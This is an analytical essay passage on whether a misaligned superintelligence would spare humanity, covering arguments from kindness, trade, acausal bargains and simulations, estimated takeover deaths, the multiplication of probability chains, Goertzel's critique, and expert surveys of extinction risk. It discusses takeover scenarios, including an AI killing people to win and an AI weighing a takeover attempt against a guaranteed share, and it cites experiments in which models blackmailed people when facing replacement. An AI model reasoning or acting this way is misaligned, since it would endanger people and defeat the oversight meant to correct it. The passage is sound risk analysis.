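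### A trace of concern left over from training

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for resources, but he doubts that an AI's concern would be exactly zero. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) collects his fuller argument. He defines kindness as willingness to help weak creatures get what they want, and estimates that people would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to such help. An AI a million times less kind would still give a trillionth of its resources.

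He has several reasons to expect at least this much concern. Humans, the only minds of this type we can observe, became somewhat kind although nobody designed them to be. A concern this small barely affects performance, so training would do little to remove it. If a mind has many jumbled preferences, at least one of them is more likely to be kind. AI systems also learn by imitating people and earn rewards for appearing considerate.

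Christiano was impressed by one counter-argument, that evolution shaped human preferences while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He concedes that an AI trained long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually stop being kind.

Soares replies that an AI could care about people in many ways, few of which would do us any good. He doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, our other values would change how we helped it, and we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it whatever it wanted.

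The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this reply. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* points out that even people who want to protect nature might remove mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly change them first. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

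Their most useful addition is a distinction between two kinds of partial success. An AI could hold all human values but give them very little weight, in which case people might get a small but pleasant share of the future. Or it could hold only some human values. For example, an AI that shared all our values except the love of novelty might make everyone repeat the same best day endlessly. Developers who see an AI behave well 95 per cent of the time can't tell from this which kind of partial success they have.

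A further comment in the same discussion warns that a "sliver of kindness" inherited from humans could resemble anyone from Buddha to Stalin.

These replies are better arguments against hoping for a good future than against hoping for survival, because people stay alive in several of the imagined outcomes. In them, concern for people is also mainly a wish about what the world should contain, whereas much ordinary human concern is for individuals who already exist. Someone who is fond of a neighbour doesn't want him replaced with a nicer one. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might likewise learn to respect the boundaries of existing beings, without having any particular plan for them.

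The blackmail experiments of 2025 show that a model's concern for people can be outweighed when it faces replacement, but they don't show that the concern disappears. A concern too weak to matter there might still be enough for an AI to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. But an AI could also place a negative value on people surviving. Christiano points out that if killing people gains an AI so little, even a slight dislike of humans, or a wish to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, would matter more than the resources.

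### Trade

Another hope is that a superintelligence would find it profitable to trade with us. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

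The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. If Freedonia could save ten hours by putting its own machines on that land, it would gain more from taking the land than from trading, which saves it only one hour. Yudkowsky compares this with the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange our atoms into a better trading partner.

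A population can shrink when a cheaper substitute appears, as happened with horses. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, also from the supplement, says that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. Some of the remaining horses were useful, and people kept others because they loved them.

Animals are sometimes spared because they are useful to a more powerful species. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* describes wolves that leave young baboons alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. People could eradicate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. That protection lasts only as long as nobody can pollinate crops more cheaply without bees.

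Trade is more promising before an AI can be sure of winning a conflict. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes making AI systems very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root, so that 1 per cent of the world is worth 0.1 to it and the whole world is worth 1. It would choose a guaranteed 1 per cent over a takeover attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success, because the attempt is worth only 0.05. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would attempt the takeover, because the guaranteed share would be worth only 0.01 to it.

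Once the risk-averse AI's chance of success rose above 10 per cent, it would attempt a takeover too, unless people improved the offer. People also could not rely on an earlier promise from the AI. In another post of 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to keep their word because they are fallible and able to hurt one another, and that the emotions behind keeping promises would probably not direct a Power's actions.

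### Keeping people for what they know

An AI might also spare people in case it needs them later. *Epistle to the Successor*, which appeals to a future AI to spare the biosphere, argues that a mind about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now. Destroying living things would limit its options. It might be able to bring them back, but this could take more resources than leaving them alone, and people it had brought back would be less inclined to trust it.

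Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would remain useful to a superintelligence. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* gives the example of chess, where a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of views, it could design minds that differed from one another more than people do and used less energy.

This reply doesn't fully answer the argument from later usefulness, which needs only a chance that something about people will turn out to matter. That chance is most valuable early on, when the AI knows least. But it gives the AI a reason to keep information about people, not necessarily to keep them alive, because records, stored DNA and scanned brains might hold most of what it wanted.

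### Bargains with distant civilisations

Yudkowsky's octillionth was an early version of another argument, in which an AI spares people because of what someone far away might do. In the simplest case, ordinary trade, an AI that spread through space might meet aliens who would pay for living humans or scans of their brains. Soares considers the sale of scans plausible.

Other versions don't require any contact. In "acausal trade", two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want and act on it, expecting the other to do the same. For example, people in some other part of reality might have built an AI that cares about them. They could have it spend resources on what our AI wants if they predicted that our AI would spare us in return. In evidential cooperation, a related idea, an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere will choose. If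 it is kind to the weak, those minds are probably kind too, perhaps to something it values.

An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation. Christiano suggests that a surviving civilisation could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, then reward the ones that behave kindly. Suppose an AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a test, and the reward for sparing people is 1 per cent of everything it could otherwise have. The expected gain from sparing them is then a hundred-millionth of that total, which is ten times the loss if sparing them means giving up a billionth.

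That calculation works only if the AI cares about rewards inside a simulation and thinks it is more likely to be rewarded for kindness than for something else. Greenblatt mentions that someone might even reward an AI for carrying out threats against people. Soares said that evidential cooperation had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely. He still did not claim to be highly confident that humanity would get no future at all, not even a small one on an asteroid or in an alien zoo.

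A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that kind aliens might not spend resources to save humans in particular. They would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. The reader added that worlds where people succeeded with AI might be so rare that they had very little to offer. The reader put the chance that an AI would care even slightly, for any reason, at 10 to 15 per cent at most, compared with Greenblatt's 85 per cent.

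Almost all of the disagreement comes from how likely each thinks it is that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Greenblatt puts the chance at about one in five, for reasons such as impatience or a race between AIs, so he gives small motives about a 70 per cent chance of saving people from industrial expansion. With the reader's figure, that 70 per cent falls to around 10 per cent.

### Deaths before anyone has won

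An AI that would be willing to spare people after winning might still kill them to win. Suppose that killing most of humanity would raise its chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent. That percentage point would be worth ten million times as much to it as the billionth of its resources it might later use to keep people alive, so only a strong concern for people would stop it.

Christiano thinks conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. If several AIs fight one another, a few days' head start could win one of them a much larger share of everything, so slowing down to spare people would put any of them at a disadvantage. A weak AI may also be more lethal than a strong one, because it might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other way to protect itself from them. Soares expects less conflict because he thinks a single AI could quickly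 gain a decisive advantage.

Greenblatt separates the causes of death in his estimates, which all assume that AIs with goals their developers didn't intend have already seized power.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | Not estimated, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
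| All causes together | Not estimated, but about 50% of people die on average | 25% |

He calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he put the chance of extinction at about one in three, then lowered it. The table's structure is more useful than its numbers, because slight concern for people can greatly reduce the risk in the first row but has very little effect on the others.

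Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. He argues that people would probably fight back rather than die passively as industry spread around them, unless they had lost all their power almost instantly. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might also limit the killing to keep human allies while it still needs them.

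### Alive but not in control

Extinction and loss of control can each happen without the other. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, which excludes power they buy from people in deals they mostly keep. A failed takeover attempt could kill everyone, for example with an engineered disease, and leave no AI in charge. If a takeover succeeded, billions of people could still live long lives, but under a system they couldn't change.

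He also defines death more broadly than usual, to include changing people so drastically against their will that they become someone else. Uploading people who agree to it doesn't count as death. By this definition, an AI that boiled the oceans but kept a few thousand unwilling people alive in a shelter would not have caused human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to keep happy people in what they call a terrarium, but they would consider even that a cosmic tragedy. Soares cares most about what becomes of the universe, so he has spent little time on whether a few people might survive. One commenter objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed, and that many take warnings of certain death literally. Christiano holds that a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people and would be a grave mistake even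 if it killed nobody. He thinks that claiming these deaths are certain adds little to the case for avoiding a takeover.

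## How probable the whole argument is

Whether a superintelligence would spare people matters only if every earlier step of the argument has happened. An estimate of the risk of extinction as a side effect therefore has to combine the probabilities of all the steps.

### Multiplying the steps

The probability of the whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its five steps, as long as we judge each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. If each step has a probability of 80 per cent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

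| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% for four steps, 10% for the other | 7% |

You can find every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion unlikely. One doubtful step is also enough to make it unlikely. Thorstad doubts that AI research can keep accelerating, so he can doubt the conclusion without disputing anything about the machine's goals.

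The condition about earlier steps makes a large difference. Suppose you think it equally likely that the early authors were broadly right about AI and that they were broadly wrong. If they were right, each step has a 90 per cent chance, and if they were wrong, each has a 10 per cent chance. Considered separately, every step has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying those figures gives 3 per cent. But the correct answer is

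0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 30 per cent

The steps in the real argument are connected in a similar way. A faster takeoff makes it easier for one system to get ahead of its rivals and leaves developers less time to find and correct a bad goal.

### Why people distrust chains

Some critics think a chain of steps makes the risk look larger than it is, because people often mistake a story that is detailed and easy to picture for a likely one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people will even rate a detailed description as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, although the detailed one cannot be more probable. A list of steps may also be incomplete. If extinction also requires that no government shuts the project down, and the chance of this is 80 per cent, the 33 per cent estimate falls to 26 per cent.

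El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects instead that nobody has observed any link in the chain in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that this should make us more sceptical. His evidence on the first link is out of date, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it did not conclude that the improvement sustains itself. The lack of observations is weak evidence against the later links, because even if the argument is sound, we wouldn't expect to see indifference in a superintelligence before anyone had built one.

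Defenders reply that splitting a claim into steps makes it look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump won, though that alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances at the fourth should go up.

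People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 per cent. If someone is nearly certain of ten things but cautiously gives each a probability of 90 per cent, the product is only 35 per cent. A sceptic can therefore make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

A third problem is that a chain may leave out alternatives. Luuk breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions, one of which holds if the AI either already knows enough to gain decisive control or learns enough quickly. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it already knows enough and, if it doesn't, a 40 per cent chance that it learns enough quickly. The condition then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 per cent, but someone who forgot the first possibility would put it at 40 per cent.

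The essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* shows how much an estimate depends on judgements outside the chain of claims. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction.) Its author assigned probabilities to 11 claims and got 37.5 per cent. This seemed far too high to the author, who adjusted for possible biases and got 3.38 per cent. A year later the author had raised the estimate, partly because some of the 11 probabilities had changed. The adjustment for bias cut the original result by more than nine-tenths, so the two decimal places don't mean much.

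We can't tell from either side's objection whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. The steps are most useful for finding where two people disagree. If one gives the whole argument a probability of 30 per cent and the other 1 per cent, they can compare their figures for each step and discuss the step where they differ most.

### Other ways for AI to kill people

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, including people using AI to make biological weapons. In the AFP report published by Prothom Alo, Stuart Russell describes an AI that spreads new diseases because people are obstructing its goals, or tricks countries into a nuclear war. He thinks human misuse is the greater danger for the next year or two.

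These possibilities add to the total risk from AI, but they don't make the argument about side effects more probable. Suppose someone gives extinction through side effects a 3 per cent chance and all other ways for AI to cause extinction another 5 per cent. If a new study persuades them that terrorists could easily use AI to design a virus, they might raise the 5 per cent to 9. The total rises from 8 to 12 per cent, but the 3 per cent doesn't change. It might fall, because a pandemic or nuclear war could destroy the industry that a takeoff requires.

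Some evidence bears on more than one path to extinction. If developers can't control their models' goals, both side effects and deliberate killing become more likely. But a forecast about engineered viruses doesn't help predict how an indifferent machine would behave.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was one of the first people close to the Singularity Institute to complain that it treated a possible outcome as a nearly certain one. He had held the title of Director of Research there, was still an adviser, and was building a general AI system, OpenCog. After the Institute's supporters filled the comments on his blog with warnings that his project could kill everyone, Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

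His name for the Institute's view was the "Scary Idea". It holds that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to that, is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for this, so he put one together from things he had read and heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
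2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for ours.
3. Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people have little hope of stopping them.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will probably produce an AI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible but had no firm view on it, since great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He thought human values had changed often enough to count as fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He had no strong opinion on how such a takeoff would end.

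He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but said that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early systems for destruction. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe, and thought that people would die during the wait for a proof from diseases that AI might have cured. He proposed building early systems, studying how they behaved, and then deciding together whether to go on.

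Some supporters of the Institute replied that Goertzel's own summary was the argument he claimed not to have found. Others said he had misunderstood the problem with human values, which is mainly that programmers would fail to give an AI roughly the right values in the first place, and less that an AI with those values would drift. One compared a self-improving AI to ordinary software, where untested parts nearly always contain bugs. Another pointed to human psychopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't require empathy.

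Supporters also argued that even a low probability justifies drastic precautions when everyone's future is at stake. This may be a good reason to study the problem, but it does not answer Goertzel's complaint, because supporters who rely on it give up the claim that extinction is highly likely. A critic can also invent any number of improbable disasters with equally large stakes.

The best reply concerned a risk that Goertzel himself accepted. He feared that reckless people might take early systems and hurry to build a superhuman AI that "does bad things of its own volition", and one reader asked how this differed from the Scary Idea. The two differ in how likely they are and who causes them, but the danger is much the same. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that humanity was on a risky course in general.

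Goertzel was right about the argument as he stated it. The first premise implies little about AI systems that developers train and select, and nobody had shown that the third and fourth were probable. His plan to learn from early systems has also worked in part, since much of the best evidence on models' values comes from experiments on models too weak to cause a catastrophe. But he expected humanity to choose the next steps together once it had this knowledge, and so far competing companies have mostly made those choices.

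### What researchers say in surveys

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes the newest survey, a small online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Cybernews asked how plausible it is that a system capable of improving itself will be a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 per cent said very plausible, 33 per cent somewhat plausible and 8 per cent not at all plausible. These answers don't give a probability of extinction, because respondents rated plausibility and a major risk could fall short of extinction.

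Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Eleven of the researchers were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine came from universities. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

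The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no people. This definition doesn't specify how fast capabilities would grow or distinguish exponential growth from a runaway. Participants worried most often about concentrated power and secret progress, so their concern about automated research doesn't imply that they expected everyone to die. The sample is also skewed towards people who take the subject seriously, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations and an AI safety training programme.

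The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. The group e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent responded, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

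The general question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18 per cent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and another quarter were at or above 25 per cent. He concludes that there is no expert consensus for an outsider to trust.

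In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts also asked about an argument that if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The scenario it describes is much slower than a hard takeoff in the 2001 sense.

None of these questions about extinction is specifically about side effects. Someone could answer 10 per cent because they fear engineered viruses, or because they expect machines to take control and leave everyone alive, and still think the side-effects argument is absurd. We can treat their answer as an upper limit on the probability they give to extinction through side effects, but we can't tell how much lower their estimate is.

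The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 round, researchers put the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 at 50 per cent. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If researchers are this inconsistent about when AI could replace human labour, a change from 5 to 10 per cent in their estimate of a catastrophe may not mean much.

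### Hinton, Hubinger and Irving

In 2026 several well-known researchers gave their own estimates. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, explained his in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

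| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than people, with no date given |

Hubinger's estimate is the closest to the hard-takeoff argument. He considers today's chatbots a low risk and says he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Hinton's examples include manipulation, engineered viruses and cyberattacks. None of the three gives a separate figure for side effects.

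SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with 12 current and former employees of leading laboratories. Irving compared the odds to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented. These researchers have also read the same arguments and one another's work, so their estimates are not independent evidence.

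The figures have changed as people repeated them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade", but then describes his estimate as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that forecasters have no good basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable past cases and no tested theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI experts have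 special evidence that would make their judgement reliable.

Hinton largely agrees. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", and he has called such figures wild guesses. Irving says he isn't claiming precision either. He uses 50 per cent to convey that basic disagreements are unresolved and may stay that way until it is too late to act.

The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's argument that predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless". She notes that a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, while superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The events and dates differ, but not by enough to explain an eightyfold gap. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are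 probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless, since she must have some reason to prefer the lower figure.

Even without giving a number, a company that trains a more powerful model or a government that bans one is implicitly judging whether the risk is small enough to accept. A rough estimate at least lets others examine its basis. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against any policy that would be right if the probability were 10 per cent and wrong if it were 1 per cent, because nobody can tell the two apart with the evidence we have.

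Waiting will not help much to show which estimate of the risk is right. If one person puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent, they give survival probabilities of 99.9 and 90 per cent. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. Forecasts about the earlier steps in the argument, such as how fast AI research will accelerate or whether models will stay within their instructions, are much easier to check.
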